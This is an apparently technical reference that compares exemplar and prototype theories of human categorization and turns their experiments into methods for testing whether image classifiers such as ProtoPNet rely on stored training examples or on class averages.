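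The effect persisted in the next experiment, where the twins differed in body shape instead of spots. People misclassified 45% of twins from the opposite category and only 3% of twins from the same category, and this time the practice animals showed no such difference. A separate group had judged these twins to be more similar to the originals than the twins with changed spots were, choosing them 76% of the time.

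The same design works on networks. An auditor can look for images that resemble a training image of another class and check whether the network gives them that class's label. But those images may be difficult to classify for other reasons, such as lying near the boundary between the classes, so the auditor should compare them with equally difficult images that don't resemble a training image of the other class.

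### Strategies that shift during learning

The results of a transfer test also depend on when in learning it is given. Johansen and Palmeri tracked individual learners in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002). Early on, people classified new items by a single informative property, as if following a simple rule. Later they used several properties, and their responses fitted similarity to remembered examples. Smith and Minda had instead reported that, when the categories were large and well separated, responses were prototype-like at first and exemplar-like later.

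Johansen and Palmeri thought they had strong evidence that the information people use changes, but they called it "a far thornier issue" whether the underlying system also changes, with one kind of memory replacing another.

In an earlier experiment, people learned categories of six-digit items. Each category had one exception, such as 111101 in the category whose prototype is 000000. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes a single model that first puts the exceptions in the wrong category and only later gets them right. This resembles a change from prototypes to exemplars, although the model stays the same throughout.

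An auditor should therefore run transfer tests on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network that developers save during training. The final network matters most because people will use it, but tests on earlier copies may still distinguish exemplar from prototype theories on items that the final network classifies with near certainty.

For ProtoPNet, the obvious checkpoints are just before projection, just after it, and after the final layer's weights change. If closeness to a particular training image has the same effect before and after projection, the effect doesn't depend on the network storing an exact copy of a patch from that image.

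### What transfer tests have found in networks

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted these experiments for neural networks. Their main test, partial exposure, is easiest to explain with coloured shapes. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", and must name a green circle. Colour separates the training items, so both a rule and overall similarity suggest "dax". They call this the zero-shot condition because the learner has never seen a circle.

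In the partial-exposure condition, the learner also sees a purple circle called a "fep". A learner that uses the rule "green means dax" should still call the green circle a dax. A learner that relies on overall similarity now has conflicting evidence, because the green circle matches a dax in colour and a fep in shape. The drop in accuracy from the zero-shot condition to partial exposure measures how much the learner relies on similarity.

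A drop could also occur because shape is easier for a network to learn than colour. To check for this, Dasgupta and colleagues added a cue-conflict condition, in which the learner trains only on the green diamond and the purple circle. Colour and shape predict these labels equally well, so the label the learner gives the green circle shows which feature it relies on more.

The first tests used simple models. A linear classifier, which behaves like a rule here, showed no drop. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training data, showed a large drop, and small neural networks fell in between. The next test used real data. A text network learned to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Its accuracy on the held-out combination fell from 84% to 30%, although the cue-conflict condition showed that the word was also easier for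 the network to learn than the sentiment.

The results on photographs of faces are closer to an image audit. Dasgupta and colleagues trained residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on six pairs of features. The networks tended to rely on similarity, even after the researchers accounted for which feature was easier to learn. One network was trained to identify men and tested on blond men, whom it had never seen. It got 75% right when its training data contained no blond people, but 60% when the data included blond women, even though those photographs were consistent with the correct rule.

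Dasgupta and colleagues call this behaviour exemplar-based, meaning that a network uses many features instead of a few, which it can do without storing any examples. Suppose again that each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. The exemplar model's probability of "dax" for the green circle falls from 0.77 in the zero-shot condition to 0.43 under partial exposure. The prototype model's also falls, from 0.77 to 0.65, because the average fep is now halfway between a diamond and a circle. But Dasgupta and colleagues kept the two labels equally common. If the learner sees the green diamond twice to keep the labels balanced, the exemplar figure rises to 0.61, which is hard to tell from 0.65. Partial exposure therefore barely separates stored examples from averages, although it does separate rules from similarity.

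Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the test on transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. A transformer can learn the training items by adjusting its weights, or it can receive them in its context, the input it reads just before answering. On artificial data, transformers gave completely rule-like answers when they learned the items through their weights, but split their answers evenly between the two similar cases when they received the items in context.

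That contrast depended on earlier training. When Chan and colleagues first trained a transformer on sequences that required a rule, it used rules from context too. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed rules from context, while one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity.

Later work has found both patterns. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers fell back on memorization however the information entered their context, which fits Chan and colleagues' result. It credits *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) with a test that leaves out a whole region of a grid of arithmetic problems. In that test, transformers about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, relied on nearby cases even though the problems followed a simple rule.

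*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses a sharper test, in which relying on similarity leads to the wrong answer. The rule is parity, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single input flips the answer, so the closest neighbours of a missing case all have the opposite answer. With three inputs and the case 111 left out, the exemplar model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.23. A two-layer transformer nevertheless predicted missing cases with up to 100% accuracy.

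That experiment shows that transformers can learn a rule that extends beyond their examples, but not that a given transformer has done so. The results vary with the task, the training and the source of the information, so an auditor can't use a test on one network to infer how another classifies.

### Building transfer items from photographs

Medin and Schaffer's first experiment is a better template for image audits than the 5-4 categories, because its critical comparisons use only new items. People learned 1111, 1010 and 0101 as A, and 0000, 1011 and 0100 as B. They then saw new cards such as 0111 and 1000. Each is one digit from its own category's prototype and three from the other, so the prototype model assigns each to its own category with probability 0.92.

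However, the new cards have different neighbours. Card 0111 is close to two A cards and no B cards, while 1000 is close to one of each. The exemplar model therefore gives 0.75 for 0111 and 0.58 for 1000. People followed the exemplar model's ordering on all three such pairs, both immediately and a week later.

An image audit needs the same arrangement: two new photographs that are equally far from the class average but unequally close to one training image. Photographs don't come with digits, so the auditor has to search for suitable pairs:

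1. Choose a space in which to measure distance, and find the position of every photograph in it.
2. Pick a training image $t$ that lies well away from the other training images of its class.
3. Search photographs that the network has never seen for pairs $u$ and $v$ that are equally far from the class average $m$, and equally far from the averages of the main rival classes, but with $u$ much closer to $t$.
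4. Use the exemplar and prototype formulas to predict the network's response to each pair, and decide how large a difference would count as evidence.
5. Run the photographs through the network and record the logits as well as the labels.

If distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, the search in step 3 has a simple geometry:

$$\|u - t\|^2 = \|u - m\|^2 + \|t - m\|^2 - 2\,(u - m)\cdot(t - m)$$

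For two photographs at the same distance from $m$, only the last term can differ between them. The photograph closer to $t$ departs from the average in a direction more similar to $t$'s. For example, if $t$ is a sparrow photographed from behind, $u$ might be another sparrow from behind and $v$ an equally unusual sparrow with its wings spread.

The training image should be isolated because a network might store an average for each cluster. If the training set had 20 sparrows photographed from behind, storing their average would give $u$ as much of an advantage as storing any single image. Matching the distances to the rival classes also matters, because otherwise $u$ might simply be further from the boundary.

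Part-prototype networks allow a more specific test. A ProtoPNet keeps 10 prototype vectors for each species, so at most 10 training photographs of a species supply them. The auditor can build some pairs around photographs that supplied a prototype vector and others around photographs that didn't. If the network classifies by comparing images with its prototypes, closeness to a photograph should matter much more when that photograph supplied a prototype. A network that effectively stores every training image would favour $u$ in both kinds of pair, and one that relies on class averages would favour it in neither. For these pairs, the auditor should match latent patches instead of whole images, because the network compares patches.

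Even well-matched photographs differ in ways that nobody measured. Medin and Schaffer dealt with this by rotating the cards, so that each physical card played every role for some participants. Similarly, one can find a second training image that is close to $v$ instead of $u$, then train some networks with only the first image and others with only the second. If stored examples matter, swapping the first image for the second should move the advantage from $u$ to $v$. This test needs several networks of each kind because retraining alone can change the prototypes.

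Where retraining would take too much compute, the auditor can give the same pairs to an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs. If that classifier also favours $u$, the preference is not evidence of stored cases. Both methods need many pairs, because a small or noisy experiment tends to find no difference. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that this biased their first experiment, since the prototype model also predicted no difference.

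### How the wrong space gives a false verdict

All of these steps depend on the measure of distance. A hypothetical network might classify birds by bill length alone and store only the average bill length of each species. An auditor who doesn't know this might calculate distance by adding the differences in bill length and background brightness, with equal weight on each.

Each photograph's position is given as (bill, background). The average sparrow is at (0, 0) and the average of a rival species is at (4, 4). The chosen training sparrow $t$ is at (0, 3), and the test photographs $u$ and $v$ are at (0, 2) and (2, 0). In the auditor's space, $u$ and $v$ are both 2 units from the average sparrow and 6 from the average rival, but $u$ is 1 unit from $t$ and $v$ is 5. With a sensitivity of 1, the prototype model predicts a sparrow probability of 0.98 for both. Exemplar theory predicts an advantage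 for $u$ because it is closer to $t$.

The network uses only the bills. The bill in $u$ matches the average sparrow's exactly, so the network gives $u$ a 0.98 probability of being a sparrow. The bill in $v$ is halfway between the two species' averages, so $v$ gets 0.50. The auditor finds a large advantage for the photograph near $t$ and concludes that the network has stored $t$, although it stores only the two averages.

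An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and overlook stored examples. If $u$ resembles $t$ only in its background and the network ignores backgrounds, the network will show no preference for $u$ even if it stores every training image.

This problem also arose in real experiments by Thibaut and Gelaes. Each twin differed from its original in one of five features, so the two sets of twins were equally similar to the originals by a count of features. Yet changing the spots had no reliable effect, while changing the body shape had a large one. The auditor would have reached opposite conclusions about people's memory depending on which set they used.

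A ProtoPNet compares patches with prototype vectors in its latent space, where a patch closer to a prototype gets a higher similarity score by definition. That space is a natural place to test whether the network uses examples or averages, but a test there can only show whether the higher score makes a noticeable difference once the network has added it to the other scores.

Testing the claim that one bird's head *looks like* another requires a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the network, such as people's judgments. Thibaut and Gelaes collected such judgments by showing people each original with its two twins for 300 milliseconds, too briefly to compare them feature by feature, and asking which twin was more similar. An auditor could do the same with candidate photographs before choosing the pairs. If $u$ is closer to $t$ in the latent space but people think $v$ looks more like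 $t$, the network's response to that pair shows which kind of similarity it depends on.

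## What typicality gradients can and cannot show

A typicality gradient is the change in category responses or confidence as items move away from the category's centre. For example, people accept a robin as a bird more readily than a penguin. A gradient covers a whole range of items, whereas a transfer test compares responses to a few carefully chosen ones. Gradients are easy to measure in a network. Psychologists argued for decades over whether a gradient that peaks at the centre indicates a stored average, as it seems to, largely on the evidence of Posner and Keele's dot patterns.

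### Patterns that nobody saw

To make a category for this task, an experimenter places nine dots at random on a grid. This pattern is the prototype. Moving each dot slightly gives a "low distortion", and moving the dots further gives a "high distortion". People learn to sort distortions of several prototypes without seeing the prototypes or being told that they exist. The test then mixes the training patterns with the prototypes, new distortions and random patterns.

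*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) lists the results that such experiments routinely produced. Among patterns they had never seen, people classified the prototypes best, low distortions next and high distortions worst. Immediately after training, they classified the training patterns better than the prototypes. After a long delay, performance on the training patterns had fallen to the level of the prototypes or below it.

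The difference in forgetting seemed to be strong evidence for abstraction. If people had stored only the training patterns, it was hard to see why a pattern they had never seen would outlast those patterns in memory. A separate summary of the category that faded more slowly would explain this. Posner and Keele conclude in their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces, that people extract information about the prototype from stored instances "with very high efficiency".

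The prototype's advantage also appears when people aren't trying to learn categories. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, people memorized the habitats of individual animals and then guessed the habitats of new ones. Their accuracy fell with an animal's distance from its category's prototype. They did about 12 percentage points better on the prototypes than on the animals they had studied, and about 8 points better on studied animals than on new ones at the same distance from the prototype.

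### A memory with no prototype in it

Hintzman's simulation, MINERVA 2, stores a separate trace of every experience and nothing else. A trace is a list of features, each worth +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means missing information. In the dot-pattern simulations, 10 features stood for the category's name and 13 for the pattern.

To retrieve something, the model compares a probe $P$ with all the traces at once. The similarity of trace $T_i$ to the probe is

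$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j P_j \, T_{ij}$$

where $N$ counts the features that are nonzero in either the probe or the trace. Each trace becomes active in proportion to $S_i^3$. Cubing favours close matches, so a trace with a similarity of 0.8 is 64 times as active as one with a similarity of 0.2. The model then adds up all the traces, each multiplied by its activation, and the total is the "echo". If the probe is a pattern without a name, the echo fills in the name features, and the model chooses the category whose name correlates best with them.

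Hintzman stored highly distorted versions of category prototypes, each with 4 of its prototype's 13 pattern features reversed. He then probed the memory with the name of a category that had nine members. In one example, the retrieved pattern, or echo, differed in sign from the prototype on only one feature. During retrieval, the model had computed an abstraction closer to the prototype than any pattern it had stored.

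Next, he erased each stored feature with a probability of 0.75 and tested the model again. It lost less accuracy on the prototypes than on the old patterns, as people do. The difference comes from how well each matches the stored traces. An old pattern matches its own trace on all 13 pattern features, while the prototype matches each trace on nine and conflicts on four, for a net match of five. Because the model cubes similarity, the old pattern activates its own trace $(13/5)^3$, or about 17.6, times as strongly as the prototype activates each trace. While memory is intact, one exact match therefore outweighs nine partial ones.

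After the erasure, the old pattern's own trace keeps only about three pattern features and two or three name features. Nine damaged traces still support the prototype, and each name feature has a better than 90% chance of surviving in at least one of them. Hintzman describes this as a trade-off between the quality of the information about the old pattern and the redundancy of the information about the prototype. An auditor who adds noise to a network's weights and finds that its responses to average-looking images survive longest would face the same two explanations.

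Hintzman's simulation was not meant to match people's exact percentages, and the model forgot faster than people do until he stored six copies of each training pattern. It did reproduce the order of the typicality gradient, the benefit of larger categories, and people's mistaken tendency to put random patterns into large categories. The categories with three, six and nine members received 22%, 31% and 34% of the random patterns. A network's confidence in an odd-looking image may similarly depend on how many training images each class had, so an auditor should compare gradients between classes of similar size.

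Training time can distort a typicality gradient too. Posner and Keele found that people who had learned more varied patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones, which looked like evidence that variety helps abstraction. Hintzman points out that people in such studies trained until they reached a set accuracy, which took many more trials with the varied patterns. When later experimenters fixed the number of trials, people who had trained on slightly distorted patterns did better. Two networks trained to the same accuracy may likewise have had very different amounts of training.

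### One setting makes or removes the peak

An example much smaller than MINERVA 2 shows how fragile a central peak is. Suppose a category has two stored exemplars, at −1 and +1 on a single dimension, with nothing stored at 0. Similarity falls with the square of distance, a common alternative to the GCM's exponential formula. The table gives the summed similarity to the two exemplars.

| Similarity function | At 0, never stored | At 1, stored |
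|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-d^2/2)$ | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| $\exp(-d^2)$ | 0.74 | 1.02 |

Both rows use the same stored items and differ only in sensitivity. The unseen centre scores higher than the stored items with the gentler similarity function, but well below them with the steeper one. If similarity is $\exp(-c\,d^2)$, the centre loses its lead when the sensitivity $c$ rises above about 0.61.

The GCM's usual function, $\exp(-c\,d)$, doesn't put the centre ahead in this example for any value of $c$, but it can with more exemplars spread over more dimensions. Suppose ten exemplars each lie one unit from the centre in straight-line distance, one on each side along each of five dimensions. With $c = 0.5$, the centre has a summed similarity of 6.07 and each stored exemplar has 5.31. With $c = 2$, the centre has 1.35 and each stored exemplar has 1.49. Dot patterns vary in many dimensions, so exemplar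 models can easily produce a peak at the prototype.

A similarity peak at the centre is compatible with either a stored average or stored exemplars, so it can't distinguish between them. If similarity instead dips at the centre and rises towards individual training items, a single stored average can't be the whole explanation, though a few stored clusters could be.

### The dispute over steepness

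Prototype theorists then looked at how steep the gradient was. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, argue geometrically that no item can be close to all of a category's exemplars at once, because the exemplars surround the category's centre. As an item moves inwards, it gets nearer to some exemplars and further from others, so its summed similarity levels off. Similarity to a single stored prototype does not level off in this way, because an item can be arbitrarily close to the prototype.

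In the two-exemplar example, moving from 1 to 0 under the gentler function raises summed similarity by only 7%, from 1.14 to 1.21. The same move would raise similarity to a single prototype at 0 by 65%, from 0.61 to 1.

In *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* (2002), Smith and Minda asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of dot patterns. Comparisons with the training exemplars around a prototype produced flat gradients, and comparisons with the prototype itself produced steep ones. According to *Exemplar Theory's Predicted Typicality Gradient Can Be Tested and Disconfirmed*, people's actual gradients in one influential version of the task didn't fit exemplar theory, even when the exemplar model had extra flexibility.

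Macaques gave similar results. In each of two experiments that Smith and colleagues describe, the monkeys learned ten families of shapes and accepted the prototypes about as often as they could. The prototype model fit the results closely, while the exemplar model's predictions were too flat and often off by 10%. Smith and colleagues tried further simulations to make the exemplar model fit and could not, though they add that macaques may not use prototypes in every task.

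Exemplar theorists conceded that their standard model underestimated the human gradient, but they blamed the test. In this version of the task, which Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire introduced in 1993, people view 40 high distortions of one prototype, often without knowing that the patterns form a category. They then judge 84 patterns, including four showings of the prototype and 20 of its low distortions. None of the training patterns is near the centre of the category, but these 24 test patterns are, so someone who remembers the test patterns will soon have many exemplars there. People can even do the task fairly well without a training phase.

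To check this explanation, exemplar theorists built a test in which many items resembled an arbitrary pattern instead of the prototype. For each of 149 students, they picked one high distortion at random, showed it four times during the test, and added 20 low distortions of it. The prototype appeared only once. Students accepted the arbitrary pattern 71% of the time and the prototype 58% of the time. The 50 students who took the standard test accepted the prototype 75% of the time. Acceptance of the arbitrary pattern was already high in the first ten trials.

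They also found a typicality gradient when students had nothing to learn. Experimenters draw prototypes in the middle of the grid to leave room for displaced dots, so prototypes are more compact than their distortions. In one experiment, the researchers showed students only blank flashes and told them that these contained subliminal patterns. The students then rated new prototypes as more likely category members than high distortions (3.13 versus 2.94 on a five-point scale), although each pattern came from a different category.

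This means that a steep gradient in this task is poor evidence about what people stored during training. It doesn't prove that people store exemplars, because they might form a new prototype during the test, as the exemplar theorists acknowledged. The macaque results may have the same weakness, depending on how often the monkeys saw central shapes before the researchers measured the gradient.

### When a network can learn during the test

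An image classifier's weights normally stay fixed after training, so an image gets the same output whether it comes first or after 20 images of average sparrows. This removes the learning confound, and is one of the few ways in which a network is much easier to test than a person.

Some systems are not frozen in this sense. Some networks use test-time adaptation to adjust to the images they receive. A nearest-neighbour system may add new cases to its store during use. A transformer can learn from earlier test items if they stay in its context.

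A software mistake can have a similar effect. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale features using an average and a spread. These figures normally come from training, but if someone leaves the network in training mode, they come from the current batch of images, so a batch full of typical sparrows changes the result for every image in it.

The auditor can detect most of these problems by running each image alone, then again in a different order and alongside different images. The outputs should be identical apart from tiny rounding differences.

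Freezing the weights does not address the compactness problem. An average of many photographs is blurry and low in contrast, and a network may respond to the blur. One check is to blur ordinary photographs of several species equally and see whether confidence in the original class rises for them too.

### Graded odd numbers

Even a clean typicality gradient may have little to do with how people or networks decide what belongs to a category. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, explain why psychologists thought otherwise. On a scale where 1 is the most typical, people rated apples 1.3 as a fruit and olives 6.2. People are also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is, and make fewer errors on typical members. Like the unequal ratings of robins and eagles, these results seemed to count against the view that concepts are definitions.

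*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) challenged the inference from graded typicality to graded membership, using categories whose definitions everyone knows. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and did the same for even numbers. Yet an odd number is any whole number that doesn't divide evenly by two, so 12 isn't odd even though it resembles 11 and 21. Typicality ratings can therefore be graded even when membership follows an all-or-nothing rule.

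Later evidence makes the separation less clear. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, and that a sizeable minority thought 400 was more even than 798. People made these errors without time pressure, even though they could state the full definition. So typicality sometimes affects the decision itself, even where a rule ought to settle it. Neither typicality ratings nor a network's confidence scores can show whether that has happened.

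### Measuring a gradient in a network

For a part-prototype network, a gradient test can extend the earlier comparison between training images that supplied a prototype vector and images that didn't. The test moves an input between the average of a class, the source image of one prototype vector, and a matched training image that supplied none. The matched image should be as far from the class average as the source image is, and about as isolated from other training images.

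In ProtoPNet, the paths should run between latent patches that show the same body part, because averaging every patch in a sparrow photograph would mix heads with sky. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Average the latent patches for one body part, such as the head, over the training images of the class. Find the corresponding patches in the source image and the matched image.
2. Join each pair of these three points with a straight line. For endpoints $a$ and $b$, the points on the path are $z(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)a + \lambda b$, with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 1.
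3. Put each point in place of the head patch in a new photograph of the species, leaving the other 48 patches alone. Any change in the output then comes from the moving patch.
4. At every step, record the prototype's similarity score, the logit of the class and its lead over the nearest rival.
5. Look for new photographs whose head patches lie close to each path, and check that they give similar results.
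6. Repeat the test for many prototype vectors, and run the new photographs through an ordinary classifier trained on the same data.

The real photographs matter because a point halfway between two latent patches may not correspond to any possible image. The network's confidence could drop at such a point because no real head could produce it.

The logits matter because probabilities can hide a peak or fail to have one. Suppose a network really does compare birds with two stored averages, at positions 0 and 4 on a scale of bill length, using the similarity $\exp(-d^2)$. For a bill at position $x$, the probability of the first species is

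$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(8x - 16)}$$

The model's confidence keeps rising as $x$ drops below 0, because the bill's squared distance from the rival category's average grows faster than its squared distance from its own category's average. A true prototype model can therefore be most confident about a bill well beyond its prototype.

ProtoPNet's scoring formula can also mislead, because it produces a spike at the source image. Suppose the class average lies at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype vector. On the way from the class average to the source image, the prototype's score is 0.69 at the start, 1.61 halfway, 4.61 after nine tenths of the path and 9.21 at the end. More than half of the rise comes in the last tenth. Auditors can learn little from this spike about new photographs, which seldom land so close to a prototype vector. It is more useful to compare scores along the middle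 of the path, where new photographs are more likely to lie.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| The lead shrinks as inputs approach a rival class | Any well-trained classifier does this |
| Confidence is high at the class average | A stored average, many stored exemplars or an ordinary network could produce it |
| Confidence is high on both training images | Training on the correct labels is enough to explain it |
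| Confidence dips between the two training images | Stored cases with high sensitivity are possible, and so are unnatural blends |
| New photographs near the source image have a larger lead than equally typical ones near the matched image | Evidence that the prototype matters, if the ordinary classifier shows no such difference |
| New photographs near both images have the same lead | The prototype may have little effect on these decisions |

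An ordinary classifier can also show the central peak because its features often cluster around class averages. Comparing the source image with the matched image is therefore more informative than comparing either image with the average.

A result of no difference also needs careful interpretation, because several of a species' ten prototype vectors may represent similar heads. An input that moves away from one of them may move towards another, leaving the class logit almost unchanged even though both contribute to it. Recording all ten scores along the path would show whether this is happening.

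## Fitting exemplar and prototype models to a classifier's outputs

Transfer tests and typicality gradients depend on a few carefully chosen images, whereas model fitting uses all of a network's responses. The auditor writes each theory as a formula, adjusts the formula's parameters so that its predictions match the network's outputs as closely as possible, and compares how well the formulas fit.

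Psychologists used this method for years on the assumption that the model closest to the data must be closest to the truth. Pitt and Myung explain in *When a good fit can be bad* that this assumption is reasonable only when the data contain no random error. Otherwise, a flexible model can fit both the underlying process and the errors, and so fit the data better than a correct but less flexible model.

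A fitting procedure that guards against this and other known mistakes has seven steps:

1. Choose the feature space in which the models will measure similarity.
2. Write down the candidate models, including an exemplar model, a prototype model, several cluster models and a rule.
3. Collect the network's outputs for images from outside its training set, keeping classes and training runs separate.
4. Choose a measure of misfit.
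5. Adjust each model's parameters on some of these images.
6. Compare the models' predictions for the remaining images.
7. Run model recovery: generate artificial outputs from each model, and check that the analysis picks the model that produced them.

### The feature space

Both formulas start from distances, so the same outputs can favour either theory depending on where the images are placed in the space. Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths modelled more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 photographs from ten everyday categories. When they took the photographs' coordinates from machine-learning systems such as deep networks, simple prototype models predicted the judgments about as well as exemplar models. Exemplar models did slightly better in a 2017 analysis with deep-network features, and they have also done better in experiments in which people learn to classify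 rocks.

The feature space can't fully explain these differences. People know what cats and trucks are before the experiment, while someone learning about rocks sees a limited set of samples and may memorize them. But deep features can help prototype models because training tends to pull the images of each class together. If a class's images all lie at nearly the same point, each of its $n$ exemplars is about as similar to a new image as the class average is. The summed similarity is then about $n$ times the similarity to the average, and the $n$ cancels out when classes are the same size. The two models then make almost the same predictions, so comparing them gives little evidence about either theory.

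The last layer before the output is a particularly bad space for fitting these models to an ordinary classifier, because a prototype model with freely placed prototypes can match a linear output layer exactly. Part-prototype networks have a similar problem. In ProtoPNet's latent space, the network's own scoring formula fits perfectly, which the auditor already knew from reading the code. Fitting is more informative in a space that the network doesn't use, such as one built from people's similarity ratings or from a separately trained network. Using at least two spaces helps, because a result that changes between them reflects the spaces rather than the classifier.

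Psychologists typically estimate one attention weight for each of a handful of features. A ProtoPNet latent patch has at least 128 dimensions, and 128 adjustable weights could fit many chance patterns in a few hundred images. To reduce this risk, the auditor can keep only the few directions along which the images vary most, or give every dimension the same weight.

### The candidate models

In a comparison between one exemplar model and one prototype model, one will always fit better, even if the network does something else. The varying abstraction model, which Vanpaemel and colleagues applied to the 5-4 categories, adds every intermediate model. Each model divides the items in each category into clusters and averages the items within each cluster. Five items can be divided in 52 ways and four items in 15, which gives 52 × 15 = 780 models.

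A class of 30 photographs can be divided into clusters in about $8 \times 10^{23}$ ways, so the auditor can test only a sample of them. One option is to use a standard clustering method to find 2, 5 or 10 clusters per class, then compare these models with the pure prototype model, which has one cluster per class, and the pure exemplar model, which has one per photograph. If the five-cluster model predicts the outputs better than either of these, neither pure theory describes the network well.

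Rule models also need to be tested fairly. Smith and Minda fitted rules based on one or two features to people's responses, and these fit far worse than a prototype model. However, their prototype model allowed for random guessing and their rules did not, so a person who followed a rule carelessly would have fit that rule poorly. For a network, an appropriate rule model would let confidence rise gradually with distance from the rule's boundary.

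A model with flexible parameters can also fit results that seem to support a rival theory. In one experiment, people sorted items that varied in orientation and one other property. The best boundary between the categories was a sloping line that depended on both properties, but people's boundaries were too shallow, as if they were influenced by a verbal rule about orientation, which would give a horizontal boundary. Exemplar theorists replied that orientation was the more useful dimension. Giving it more attention would in effect stretch the space along that dimension, so comparing items with stored examples would also produce a shallow boundary.

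The exemplar theorists admitted that they came up with some of their other explanations of this kind after seeing the results. To avoid this, an auditor can estimate attention and sensitivity on one set of images, then check that the same values fit a different set. The auditor can also record whether each model predicts the correct order of the conditions, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can often match exact percentages even if it is wrong about how the classifier works.

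### The dispute over response scaling

Much of the argument about model fitting in psychology concerned a single parameter. The argument grew out of Smith and Minda's experiments on whether people change strategies as they learn. Students sorted 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", into two categories. Each word had six letters, with two possible letters in each position, so it could be coded as six binary digits. Some students learned categories that each contained an exception, a word that looked as if it belonged to the other category.

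Smith and Minda divided the training into blocks of 56 trials and fitted both models to each student separately. They measured misfit as the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed proportions, so lower numbers are better. In an experiment with 560 trials, the prototype model fitted the categories with exceptions better early on (0.47 against 0.56), but the exemplar model fitted them much better by the end (0.30 against 0.65). For categories without exceptions, the prototype model had an early advantage in one experiment but not in the other. With smaller categories, it never fitted better than the exemplar model.

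They traced the exemplar model's early failure to the way it uses stored items. The word 010000 shares five of its six letters with category A's prototype, so a simple count gives 83% support for A. Comparing the word with every stored item also counts those items' atypical letters, which lowers the support to 69%. An exception matches its own stored copy, which makes it easier to classify. The exemplar model therefore predicted fairly similar accuracy on all the words, but beginners did well on the prototypes and very poorly on the exceptions.

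Exemplar theorists had a remedy, which Nosofsky and Safa Zaki used in a reply in 2002. They raised each category's summed similarity to a power $\gamma$, the response-scaling parameter:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{S_A^{\gamma}}{S_A^{\gamma} + S_B^{\gamma}}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the summed similarities of item $i$ to the exemplars of A and B. When $\gamma$ is 1, this is the ordinary GCM. Larger values move the response probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If the ordinary model gives A a probability of 0.60, setting $\gamma$ to 3 raises it to 0.77.

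Navarro (2006), in *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process*, gives a psychological reason for the parameter. Suppose a person recalls stored examples one at a time, and recalls those similar to the current item more often. Each recalled example counts as one vote for its category, and the person answers as soon as one category leads by $\gamma$ votes. For whole-number values of $\gamma$, this process gives exactly the formula above. Of two people who store the same examples, the more cautious one has the higher $\gamma$.

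Another argument for including $\gamma$ is that it makes the comparison between the two models fairer. In the exponential prototype model from the start of this reference, raising similarity to the power $\gamma$ turns $\exp(-c\,d)$ into $\exp(-c\gamma\,d)$, which only changes the sensitivity, so that model can already make its responses more decisive without changing anything else. In the exemplar model, the sensitivity also controls how many stored items matter, so separating the two effects requires a second parameter.

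Smith and Minda objected that $\gamma$ did more than this, warning that it could make an exemplar model behave like a prototype model. With $\gamma$, the exemplar model could fit the early responses, but only when $\gamma$ was about 3.4 and sensitivity was about 2. Those values were close to the ones at which the exemplar model best imitated their prototype model.

### Can the exemplar model imitate a prototype?

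The made-up categories from earlier show how this imitation works and where it can fail. Category A has items of length 1, 2, 3 and 10, and category B has items of length 7, 8 and 9. The table gives the probability of A for three lengths.

| Model | Length 4 | Length 6 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, $c = 1$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Exemplar, $c = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
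| Exemplar, $c = 1$, $\gamma = 3$ | >0.99 | <0.01 | 0.86 |
| Exemplar, $c = 0.3$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Exemplar, $c = 0.3$, $\gamma = 10$ | >0.99 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Raising $\gamma$ alone makes the exemplar model less like the prototype model at length 10, because $\gamma$ can only push a probability further from 0.5. To imitate the prototype model, the exemplar model also needs a lower sensitivity. With $c = 0.3$, distant exemplars count for more and the outlier's match with itself counts for less, so its probability falls just below 0.5. A large $\gamma$ then pushes it much lower. An auditor who tested only lengths 4 and 10 could easily mistake the last row for a prototype model. At length 6, halfway between the two averages, the same settings give 0.04, while the prototype model gives 0.50.

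Navarro looked for imitation more widely by simulating 1,000 categories, each with ten examples scattered along one dimension. For new items inside the range of the examples, the exemplar model's similarities had little in common with similarity to the prototype at most values of $\gamma$ up to 10. For new items at the edge of the range, the resemblance increased sharply with $\gamma$. This may be a problem for image audits, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, new photographs usually lie outside the region that the training images enclose, which is where Navarro found the strongest imitation.

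He also describes how $\gamma$ could act like a change in what the person has stored. With two exemplars, $a$ and $b$, and $\gamma = 2$, the category's similarity becomes

$$(s_a + s_b)^2 = s_a^2 + 2\,s_a s_b + s_b^2$$

The middle term is large only for items that resemble both exemplars, much as if the person had stored a blend of the two. With more exemplars and higher values of $\gamma$, these blends fill the space between the stored exemplars. A model that stores only exemplars can then behave as though it also stored many small summaries of them.

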